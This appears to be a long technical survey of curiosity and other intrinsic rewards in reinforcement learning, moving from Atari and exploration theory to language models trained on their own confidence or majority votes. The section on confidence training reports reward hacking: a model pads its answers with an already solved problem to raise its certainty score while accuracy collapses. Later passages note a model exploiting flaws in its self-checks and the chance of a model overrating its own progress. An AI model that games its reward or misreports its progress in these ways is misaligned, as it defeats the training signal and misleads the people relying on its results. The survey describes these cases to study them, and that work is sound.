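In Pong, a curious agent finds surprises by keeping a rally going, but a player can only score by ending it. The agent learned to return the ball very well but had no reason to win. In terms of the three questions about replacing external reward, it is competent but doesn't do what a person who wanted to win at Pong would want.

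Burda and colleagues also had to stop the agent from learning the task through the signal that an episode has ended. Reinforcement learning agents usually receive this signal and count all later reward as zero. The curiosity reward is a squared error, so it can't be negative, and an agent with no other reward always has something to gain by staying alive. With γ = 0.99, even a flat reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to an agent that survives forever, and nothing to one whose game has just ended. In Breakout, that flat reward is enough for a high score without any curiosity. If the rewards were all negative, the agent would try to end the game as fast as possible.

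Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. After a death, the agent returned to the start and estimated future reward as if dying were an ordinary step in the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, but only because it sent them back to an opening scene that no longer surprised them.

This makes the result more convincing, but it also shows how much the agents' caution depended on the reset. A surprise-seeking agent avoids death only if what follows is predictable. The same reward might encourage a robot to fall down the stairs the first time, since it would land somewhere new.

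### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues didn't see agents get stuck on noise in the games, so they built a maze where it could happen. It had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. The only external reward was 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. Agents that also earned a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

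Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with random features, and also with inverse features, because the agent could change the channel itself. Given enough time, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

The television therefore delayed these agents but didn't always trap them. However, once they found the goal, they had its reward to draw them away, and an agent with only curiosity would have no such reward. The experiment doesn't measure how long that agent would keep watching.

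### Adding curiosity to the score

An engineer who has access to the score would want to know whether curiosity adds anything to it. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested this on 60 Atari games. They trained a strong learning algorithm called Rainbow on the score and compared several ways of making it explore. The baseline acted at random a small part of the time.

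Researchers added four curiosity bonuses in turn. Two were pseudo-counts, which reward rarely seen screens, and one was prediction error on inverse features. The last, random network distillation, rewards the agent for its error in predicting a fixed random network's output on the current screen. That error is small for screens like those the agent has already seen, so this bonus also measures novelty.

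Researchers in this field had long concentrated on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that gives points very rarely. Agents given either a pseudo-count bonus or a random network distillation bonus averaged close to 5,000 points in it after 200 million frames, far more than the baseline. A bonus for prediction error on inverse features helped much less.

The gains didn't carry over to the six other games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as similarly hard to explore. No bonus was visibly better than the baseline on these games, and on Gravitar the baseline did significantly better. Across all 60 games, each bonus helped in a few and did about as much harm in others. After 50 million frames, for example, one of the pseudo-count bonuses had raised the score in Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228 and lowered it in Robotank from 62 to 5.

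Ali Taïga and colleagues checked whether tuning or training length explained their results. They had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so they retuned two of them on five other games, and the overall pattern stayed the same. They also trained for a billion frames instead of 200 million. On the hard games, this helped only random network distillation, and only in Montezuma's Revenge.

Their own explanation is that Rainbow already does part of what a bonus is meant to do. It stores past experience and can replay an important event far more often than the event occurred, so an agent that stumbles on a rare reward can learn from it without a bonus to send it back.

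Results on the six hard games may also be weaker evidence about curiosity than they seem. After 50 million frames, Freeway had become too easy to separate the methods, which all scored between 33 and 34, while Pitfall! was still too hard for any of them to score above zero.

This doesn't contradict Burda and colleagues, whose agents never saw the score, but it changes how much their result matters. Curious agents score points in games where points and novelty go together, and in many of those games an ordinary learner scores points anyway. Curiosity is most useful where external reward is rare, and on this evidence it clearly helped in only one game.

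### Exploring first, with the reward to follow

Another way to use curiosity is to let the agent explore before anyone has decided what it should do. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what can be guaranteed about such an agent. In the first phase, it explores without reward and records what happens. In the second, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and has to find a good policy from its records alone.

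Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, it sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. A standard learning algorithm then finds policies that get there.
2. It picks among all these policies at random, follows them, and records the results.
3. From the records, it estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state.
4. When a reward function arrives, it uses these estimates to plan.

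The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach whatever the agent does. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so if even the best policy reaches a room only once in a million episodes, that room can't add more than a millionth of an episode's maximum return. This reasoning depends on the limit on rewards, so it wouldn't cover a very unlikely disaster a million times worse than anything else.

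Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the shortfall from the best possible return that the user will accept. Leaving out logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks, the number of exploration episodes needed is at most on the order of

H⁵S²A/ε²

With high probability, the agent can then find a policy within ε of the best one for any reward function it is given, however many there are. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do this with fewer than about H²S²A/ε² episodes.

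An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs only about H²SA/ε² episodes. Not knowing it multiplies that number by S, the number of states, so an agent exploring a house with 12 rooms needs 12 times as many. This is roughly because an agent with one known reward only has to learn how good the next state will be on average, which is a single number for each action. An agent that has to be ready for any reward needs to learn the probability of every possible next state.

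Reward-free exploration needs fewer extra episodes in some settings. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for an agent that will face N reward functions instead of every possible one. It needs about H³SA log N/ε² episodes, which grows only linearly with S. Even for a million reward functions, the log N factor is only about 14. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that the gap between reward-free and reward-aware learning disappears when transitions and rewards are linear in a fixed set of features.

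The choice of intrinsic signal also affects how many episodes an agent needs. Hazan and colleagues had earlier proposed a policy that spreads its visits as evenly as possible. Jin and colleagues calculate that this could give a similar guarantee, but the number of episodes would grow with S⁵ instead of S². Among visit-count rewards, Ménard and colleagues got a better bound with a reward of 1/N for the Nth visit than others had with the usual 1/√N.

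These results are the best case for exploring without external reward, since they show that an agent can prepare for any task without knowing what it will be. But the agent still needs a reward function before it can prefer one policy to another, so this method only postpones external reward. At the end of the first phase, the agent in the house has a map that gives it no reason to prefer the pantry to the storeroom of old tools. The same map would be useful whether the agent was then told to find biscuits or to stay away from them.

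The proofs also assume a list of states that the agent can recognise and visit repeatedly. A robot with a camera has no such list, so experiments are needed to find out whether exploring first helps it.

### Practice before the task

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built a standard test for this, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*). It has four tasks for each of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each agent first practises with one body for up to 2 million steps, with only an intrinsic reward. It then gets external reward for 100,000 steps while it learns a task such as running, jumping or reaching for a particular corner. External reward is present in less than 5% of a full run.

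Earlier comparisons did not separate the effect of the intrinsic reward from that of the learning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues used the same learning algorithm for all eight methods, so that only the intrinsic reward differed. They also ran one version in which the agent received exact positions and another in which it saw only images. If a method did well with positions and badly with images, the problem was probably in interpreting the images.

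Three of the methods rewarded prediction error or disagreement between several predictions, and two rewarded variety in what the agent observed. The other three rewarded learning distinct skills. In a typical version, the agent receives a random code at the start of an episode and earns reward if another network can identify the code from the states the agent visits. The agent therefore learns a recognisably different behaviour for each code.

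Such skills can be disappointing. Belikov describes an agent in the middle of a circular area that moves a little way in a different direction for each code. The other network can guess every code, so the agent earns full reward without going far. It could earn the same reward by waving its arms in a distinct pattern for each code. The reward also doesn't indicate which skills to combine, or in what order.

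Laskin and colleagues scored each agent against one that had trained on the task itself for 2 million steps. In 2021, all eight methods made some progress, but none solved the benchmark. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2023), Rajeswar and colleagues surpassed those results, reaching about 94% of the reference score with an agent that learned from images. The agent learned a world model while practising and used it to plan once it was given the task.

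This fits the theory well. The agent mainly retains knowledge of how its body and surroundings work from its practice. It still needs a short period of external reward to learn how to use that knowledge and which of its abilities are wanted. This is good evidence that intrinsic reward can produce competence, at least for a few simulated bodies.

### How much should curiosity count?

The difficulty with the usual sum, rᵉ + βrⁱ, lies in choosing β.

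Suppose the agent in the hall knows about the biscuit, worth 1, and has never opened the right door. It thinks the door is equally likely to lead to any of eight rooms, so opening it would give 3 bits of surprise. If it expects nothing else behind the door, it will leave the biscuit only if 3β is more than 1, or β is above 1/3.

Later, when the agent has found the pantry, someone leaves a fair coin in the passage. Going on to the pantry is worth 4, while tossing the coin forever gives a surprise reward worth 10β in total, as calculated earlier. The agent will stay with the coin if β is above 0.4. So β has to lie between 0.33 and 0.4, and nobody could have worked out that range without already knowing the house.

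The best weight for an exploration bonus, β, is also hard to guess in practice. When Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, the best β was 0.1 for one pseudo-count and 0.0005 for the other, although both used the same formula and differed only in the model that estimated the counts. When they tuned the second pseudo-count on other games, its best β fell to 0.0001.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to avoid choosing a fixed weight for curiosity. The agent maximises the sum of both rewards but must earn at least as much external reward as a policy that ignores curiosity. The method raises the weight on curiosity when exploring seems to help and lowers it when curiosity starts to reduce external reward. An agent under this constraint couldn't stay with the coin for good, because a policy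 that ignores curiosity would go to the pantry.

In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) vary the weight on curiosity by state, instead of using the same weight everywhere at any one time. A small network sets a multiplier between 0.1 and 2 for each state. It learns to make the weighted curiosity reward correlate with the external reward the agent later earns. Curiosity then gets more weight in states where surprise has tended to come before external reward.

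Nguyen and Nguyen compared the adaptive agents with agents that used fixed weights and an agent with no curiosity, in five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent had to complete tasks such as finding a key, unlocking a door or opening two doors in the right order. The adaptive agents generally learned faster at first, and their results varied less from run to run. In two of these worlds, Nguyen and Nguyen tracked the multipliers over time, and most fell close to the minimum as the agent mastered the task.

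The method had no clear advantage in the fifth world, a large empty room with a goal somewhere in it. Almost every attempt ended without external reward, so the network had nothing to correlate with curiosity, and the multiplier stayed near its starting value. This limitation is awkward because very rare external reward is the main reason for adding curiosity. The method can identify where curiosity has been useful only after the agent has had some success.

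Erik Peterson and Timothy Verstynen argue that intrinsic and external rewards shouldn't be added together. Their agent treats learning and collecting reward as separate goals and pursues one at a time. It follows curiosity if the value of what it is learning exceeds the reward it is getting by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it pursues reward.

The agent in the passage would learn nothing from the coin, so it would go to the pantry. It might explore again if it found an unfamiliar door, but while exploring it wouldn't favour doors that smelled of biscuits. The rule avoids compromises that serve neither goal well, but it doesn't fully remove the need for β, because the agent still has to compare learning with reward and someone has to decide how much reward a bit of information is worth.

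All these methods rely on external reward to limit curiosity, so an agent without external reward would need some other limit.

### Would scarcity keep a curious agent moving?

Belikov suggests that hunger could solve this problem, because an agent that runs low on energy has to leave its toy and find food. Belikov has described an experiment to test this, along with two others on networks of communicating agents and on agents that set their own goals. All three were still only designs in September 2026, so this work does not yet show whether hunger solves the problem.

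Predators in a simulated world restore their energy by catching prey or finding food, and low energy makes their movements weaker and noisier. In one version, the noise in an agent's movements grows as −ln(e/e_max), where e is its energy and e_max is the most it can store. The noise is zero at full energy, about 0.7 at half and about 2.3 at a tenth. Since noise lowers the agent's empowerment, it has a reason to eat before its energy falls that low.

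Even if scarcity keeps an agent from playing until it starves, its behavior may not vary much. Belikov expects an agent in such a world to forage, play, return to base and start again, but it could go back to the same toy after every meal. Hunger gives it a reason to leave the toy, but unless food becomes hard to find, it has no particular reason to go anywhere new.

The effect should also depend on the intrinsic reward. An agent rewarded for prediction error might do the opposite of what Belikov wants, because starvation would make its movements clumsy and unpredictable, giving it a steady source of reward much as a noisy television would.

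Other agents might break up the routine by competing for toys or getting in the way. But Belikov warns that they could also settle into each keeping its own toy. Two agents that can talk might earn full empowerment by exchanging meaningless messages forever, as long as each replies predictably.

The proposed tests include a toy, a noisy television and prey that tries to escape. Belikov plans to record how long the agents spend on toys, how much ground they cover, and how low their energy gets before they head for food. One comparison would switch off the effect of energy on movement, and another would replace the prey with food that stays still. Both are needed because an agent may chase a moving animal out of curiosity rather than hunger.

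## Language models trained on their own confidence

Recent attempts to train without external reward have often used language models. Since 2025, several groups have tried rewarding a model for its own confidence, rather than for curiosity. Developers usually reward a language model through an external check, such as a known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. Supplying these answers and tests is expensive and gets harder as models take on problems that experts can't easily judge.

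### One training step with eight answers

Most of these experiments use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, each response gets a reward, and the method compares it with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

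Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times. The correct answer is 15, but five responses end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. With an external check, the two responses ending in 15 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The advantage is about +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one.

A majority vote treats the most common answer as correct. The five responses ending in 12 now get 1 and the other three get 0, so the advantages are +0.77 and −1.29. Training on the same eight responses therefore pushes the model away from the correct answer. If 12 had been correct, the vote would have given the same rewards as the external check.

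Self-certainty ignores the final answers. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability p, and self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are from being equal. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the score at one step is

−(1/V) Σ log₂(V × p)

and the reward is the average over the whole response. With only four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.62, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 3.0. If the eight responses average 16 with a standard deviation of 2, and the lone response ending in 9 scores 19, its advantage is +1.5. Training then reinforces an answer that is both wrong and unpopular, because the model wrote it with confidence.

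Rewards for low entropy work similarly. The entropies of those three sets of probabilities are 2, 1.36 and 0.24 bits, and the reward is minus the average entropy. This reward can't rise above zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps growing as the probabilities of unlikely tokens shrink.

### The gains of 2025

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained small models from the Qwen family on 7,500 maths problems, with self-certainty as the only reward. For the model with 3 billion parameters, the percentages of correct answers were:

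| Test | Original model | Trained on correct answers | Trained on self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |

The model trained on self-certainty did nearly as well in maths as the model trained with an external check, and better in programming, which neither model had practised. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole response, not only the final answer, encouraged the model to reason longer before writing code.

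The results for a smaller model show how much of such a gain can come from format. Its GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, and it started so low because it produced repetitive nonsense when it had to answer in a chat format. It probably could already do much of the arithmetic and learned to answer coherently, since it can hardly have learned school arithmetic from its own confidence. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to several reinforcement learning results from that year on similar grounds. They argue that if a paper reports better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

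Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of computing the reward. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the responses, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its responses after about 100 steps. This raised the average certainty, but accuracy collapsed. When the scorer changed along with the model, they saw no such behavior and concluded that this version was robust.

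*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The model wrote 64 responses to each question, the most common answer was treated as correct, and 32 of the responses were used for training. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

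Such a model can become more accurate than its own original majority vote. In one comparison, the trained model was right 68.1% of the time with a single response, while the original model's vote over 1,024 responses was right 50.8% of the time. Learning from one question can improve the votes on others, so the reward can improve during training.

A wrong vote also does less harm when the answers are scattered. If two responses agree on a wrong answer and the other six give six different wrong answers, those six correctly get a reward of 0, so the vote gives the right reward to six responses out of eight. In the earlier example, where five agreed on 12, only one response got the right reward.

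### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded responses at random. The maths-specialised 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. A higher score after training on a confidence reward therefore doesn't show that the reward carried information about which answers are right.

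*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty reward checks, notes that Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse, and that even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. It describes three competing explanations.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted, because its cap would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and the model does more of what it was already likely to do. Qwen was already likely to reason by writing code, and the share of its responses that did so rose from about 65% to over 90% during training, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning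 with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations, where only correct rewards brought steady improvement. The remaining explanation is that the quirk in GRPO is too small to matter and that strong models of any family can improve.

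*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) supports the idea that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has. It trained an intermediate version of OLMo-2 on random rewards, with strings of random tokens in place of questions. As long as the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Neither the rewards nor the questions contained any mathematics to learn. Qwen and Llama models showed a similar pattern, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

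### Why confidence training collapses

Most of the early successes came from short runs. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on *TTRL*, ran the training for longer. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition questions.

At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers. Then the model's responses agreed with each other more and more, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. He et al. varied the randomness of the responses, the size of each update, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of responses per question. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

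The model collapsed sooner when more responses were included in the vote. With 32 responses per question it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while with eight or fewer it lasted through a full pass. More responses make the vote a more reliable measure of which answer the model gives most often, but not of which answer is correct, and training moves the model towards its most common answer faster.

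He and colleagues compared five rewards, each with its own tuning:

| Reward | What earns it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from equal | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy at each step | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
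| Probability | High product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |

The last two kinds of failure follow from how the reward is calculated. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of a hundred tokens 0.00003, so rewarding probability favours short responses. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length, but a model can then raise its average by padding the response with phrases it can easily predict.

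Underneath these differences, He and colleagues find one mechanism, which they call sharpening. They prove it for majority voting. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and β the strength of the penalty for changing the model. If training fully optimised the reward before the next vote, the odds of that answer would change to

p/(1 − p) × e^(1/β)

In the example, the answer 12 starts with a probability of 5/8, or 63%. With β = 1, three such rounds would raise it to 82%, 92% and 97%. Real updates make only part of this change each time, but as long as the same answer keeps winning, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. For most of the other rewards, He and colleagues sketch a similar proof. Self-certainty doesn't fit that sketch, because a response can score highly on it even when the model is unlikely to write that response.

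They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding low trajectory-level entropy. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Confidence training therefore works to the extent that a model's confidence is already correlated with correctness, and the reward does not improve that correlation on the training problem.

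### Where it remains useful

Training on a small set of problems didn't cause collapse. He and colleagues gave every run 600 steps and varied only the number of problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while in runs with 512 or more, the model's answers converged on wrong ones. Training was also stable when the same 40 competition questions were used for both training and testing, which helps explain the success of *TTRL*.

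More surprisingly, the model improved on other tests even when they picked 32 problems on which its majority vote was almost always wrong. Their explanation is that a model can memorise a few answers, even wrong ones, without changing much else. The overall shift they measured was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512. This plausibly explains why the model didn't collapse, but it is a weaker explanation of why accuracy went up. Given the results with random rewards, some of that gain may have had little to do with the votes.

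Across seven models, those that took longest to collapse also gained the most from later training on correct answers. A developer could therefore use the time to collapse to help choose which model to train. This test needs no correct answers and less than a fifth of the computation that full training would need.

For longer training, He and colleagues favour checks that don't weaken as the model changes. In one experiment, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and then check its own result, which is much easier than finding a solution. At around step 200 the model began to exploit mistakes in its checking, but the checks became more accurate again and real performance kept rising. Although the model checks its own results, it is rewarded for success at a specified task, so the reward is closer to external reward than to confidence.

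### Attempts to delay the collapse

Work from later in 2026 confirms the problem and offers partial remedies. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the self-certainty training on Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, average certainty rose from 55 to 62 while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73% to zero, even though the scorer changed along with the model, an arrangement Zhao and colleagues had found robust. The decline was also much faster than the one He and colleagues saw with the same reward, so the timing evidently depends heavily on training details.

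To fix this, they sort each response's tokens from most to least certain and compare responses on ten slices of the ranking instead of on the average. One response beats another if its tokens are more certain in at least eight of the ten slices, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others (six of the other seven in a group of eight). Responses that are too short don't count, and the model learns nothing from a question on which every response gets the same reward.

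The final Qwen3-1.7B model averaged 45.3% on 12 maths and science tests, compared with 39.2% before training, 43.5% for the best version trained on plain self-certainty and 43.8% for training on correct answers. On a Llama model, however, majority voting and training on correct answers both did better than the new method. All the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the runs on test questions lasted 80 steps. The most stable setting in He and colleagues' study took about 1,000 steps to fail, so the new method may have only delayed the collapse.

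Others have tried to use majority votes more selectively. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses per question and found that very common answers were generally right and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers of middling frequency could be either. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise mainly discourages answers that are probably wrong. None of this helps when a model is consistently wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works by bringing back an external check, using outside tools to verify answers before the vote. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described the field as lacking a formal account of when to trust a model's own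 labels.

For now, confidence rewards can adapt a model to a small set of questions in a short training run that uses few resources, but they haven't replaced external reward in long runs.

### Paying for certainty and paying for novelty

Researchers call confidence rewards intrinsic because they come from the model's own outputs. Unlike curiosity, which rewards an agent for prediction errors, they reward a model for being certain. A language model's actions are its tokens, so the token-level entropy reward is the action-entropy term of the maximum occupancy principle with its sign reversed. Seeking certainty leads a model to fill its output with text it can predict perfectly, whereas an agent that seeks surprise gets stuck watching random noise on a television.

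Rewarding certainty also makes it harder to recover from a mistake. At the start of the example, the correct answer, 15, has a probability of 1/4, so about 90% of groups of eight responses will contain it at least once. After the three full rounds of sharpening, its probability is about 2%, and only about 14% of groups will contain it. If a developer then switched to an external check, there would usually be no correct response to reward.

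Some language model agents have rewards that resemble curiosity. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case where such a reward is needed. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, an agent has to focus on a red light bulb that isn't in the room, then switch it on. An agent trained with GRPO on task reward alone tries to focus on the bulb, fails, and does the same next time instead of searching the other rooms.

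EMPO² adds a novelty bonus of 1/n to the task reward, where n is the number of similar states the agent has already seen. The agent also writes short tips after each attempt and consults them in later ones, and training gradually teaches it to do without them. The average score across 19 kinds of task, where scores range from −100 to 100, was −61.3 for the untrained model, 33.2 with GRPO and 75.9 with EMPO².

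When Liu and colleagues removed the bonus on one task, mixing paints to get a particular colour, learning levelled off at a lower score. Halving or doubling the bonus, or replacing it with random network distillation, changed the speed and steadiness of learning but led to about the same final score. So the agent needed some reward for novelty, but not this particular one. The bonus can't account for the whole improvement over GRPO, though, because when the agent rarely used its tips, its performance on the same task fell back towards GRPO's.

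*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards progress instead of novelty. After each attempt, the model estimates what share of the task it completed, and the bonus is the amount by which this estimate exceeds its best average success rate so far on that task. Suppose a shopping agent finds the right product but fails to buy it, and estimates that it completed 60% of the task. If its best success rate is 25%, it gets a bonus of 0.35. Once its best success rate reaches 60%, the same partial result earns nothing. Combined with a memory of past lessons, this bonus raised success rates 8.9 to 27.1 percentage points above GRPO's in four environments.

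This bonus is less purely intrinsic than the novelty bonus because it refers to the task. It also depends on the model's rating of its own progress, so a model could earn more by overrating itself. In one version of RetroAgent, Zhang and colleagues therefore also train the model to judge whether it succeeded, with the result from the environment as the check.

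## Why a hungry agent can be right to explore when every outcome is negative

The agents described so far earned reward for novelty, learning or confidence. A hungry agent can have a good reason to explore without any such reward, even if every option gives it a negative return, because it compares its options with each other, not with zero. If staying put is worth −10 and exploring is worth −9, it should explore.

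Someone with a leaking pipe is in the same position, because they will end up poorer than they were yesterday whether they call a plumber or let the pipe leak.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of looking

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 sits in the hall. Hunger gives it a reward of −1 at each step, so if it stays there forever, its return is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

An unopened door may lead to a pantry with enough food to end the agent's hunger for good. Searching takes three steps, each with a reward of −2, of which −1 is for hunger and −1 is for effort. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards total −2 − 1.8 − 1.62 = −5.42. With probability p, the agent finds food and receives no further penalties, so a successful search is worth −5.42. Otherwise, it gives up and stays hungry. Endless hunger starting three steps from now is worth 0.9³ × (−10) = −7.29, so a failed search is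 worth −5.42 − 7.29 = −12.71.

The expected return from searching is therefore

−5.42 − 7.29 × (1 − p)

This is better than −10 when p is above 2.71/7.29, or about 0.37. At p = 0.5, searching is worth about −9.07, so the agent should search. Half the time it will end up worse off than if it had stayed in the hall, and even a successful search has a negative return. Searching is still better because it gives the agent a good enough chance of ending a penalty that would otherwise continue forever.

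The agent could also keep searching if there were always another unopened door with the same odds. At p = 0.5, this would raise the value of searching to about −8.53, but the break-even probability would stay at 0.37.

### What the information is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by choosing after learning something than by choosing without it. Suppose the agent could smell, without any penalty, whether there was food behind the door. It would search if there was food, for a value of −5.42, and stay put if there wasn't, for −10. At p = 0.5, the average is −7.71, compared with −9.07 without the smell, so the information is worth about 1.36.

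If the agent already knows whether there is food, the smell is worth nothing. The smell is worth most, about 1.7, when p is 0.37 and the agent has no reason to prefer either option. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) applies this way of valuing information to reinforcement learning and traces it to work by Howard in 1966. When an agent is confident of its Q-values, learning any of them exactly is worth close to nothing, so the agent takes the action that looks best.

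Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the value of what an agent has learned as how much it raises the return an ideal explorer could expect from the same place. Under this definition, searching an empty part of a maze has value because it leaves less of the maze to search, while watching a noisy television for hours can have none.

This ideal explorer is called Bayes-optimal. It starts with a probability for each world it might be in and updates those probabilities with each observation. It then chooses the course of action with the highest expected return, taking into account what it will learn along the way and how it will use that knowledge.

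Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to a nearby bush gives a reward of -5. There is a 10% chance that eating there gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420. Going to the bush and staying there whether or not it has food is worth an expected 280. But a caterpillar that goes to the bush and returns to the weed if it finds no food can expect 600.

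The difference between 280 and 600 comes entirely from the agent's ability to act on what it finds. An agent that plans as if it will never learn anything doesn't account for this, so it stays on the weed forever.

A Bayes-optimal agent needs no curiosity reward, because its expected return already includes the value of information. It may seem curious, but, as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* points out, it places no intrinsic value on information. Adding a curiosity bonus can make it perform worse. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) describes an agent that planned using its beliefs about which doors were open. When it also got a large bonus for changes in those beliefs, it crashed into doors more often, since crashing into a door is a quick way to learn about it.

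Planning this way is intractable in general, so *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) instead uses a bonus for uncertainty, which takes less computation.

Being Bayes-optimal also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the best option. If the hungry agent puts p at 0.3, it is right to stay in the hall, and nothing that happens there will change its estimate. If that estimate is accurate, three in ten such agents will never leave the hall even though the pantry next door is full. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a remedy called BayesExp, in which the agent follows a knowledge-seeking policy for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount. The designer lowers that threshold towards zero over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. In the long run it acts as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start, but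 it gives up some expected return before then.

### What removes the reason to search

A sated agent, one that isn't hungry and won't be again, has no reason to open the door, however likely it is to find food. Staying in the hall is worth 0, while searching brings a reward of −1 per step for effort, or −2.71 in total, and finding food adds nothing. Smelling the food would also be worth nothing to the agent.

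An agent that is full now but expects to be hungry later can still have a reason to explore. Suppose hunger will start in three steps and last forever unless the agent finds food, and p is again 0.5. Never searching is worth −7.29, and waiting until hunger starts before searching is worth −6.61. Searching at once is worth −6.36, because the agent can finish just as it starts to need the food. With more than three steps to spare, it should wait until there are three left. So being full removes the reason to explore only if the agent won't be hungry later or can't keep what it finds.

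Hunger isn't always enough to make searching worthwhile, either. If effort costs e per step, hunger costs h per step and the search takes n steps, the agent should search only when

p > (e/h) × (1 − γⁿ)/γⁿ

With the original numbers, the right-hand side is 0.37. It would be above 1 if the effort penalty were 3 per step instead of 1, or if the search took seven steps instead of three. In either case, searching wouldn't be worthwhile even if the agent were certain to find food.

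A short horizon has a similar effect. With a discount factor below about 0.79, the agent values the future too little for food three steps away to be worth the effort. An agent that doesn't discount but has a fixed number of steps to live should search at p = 0.5 only if it has more than nine left. With a discount factor of 0.8, the caterpillar should stay on its weed, because staying is worth 105 and exploring about 100. These calculations leave out death from starvation, which can make larger risks worth taking.

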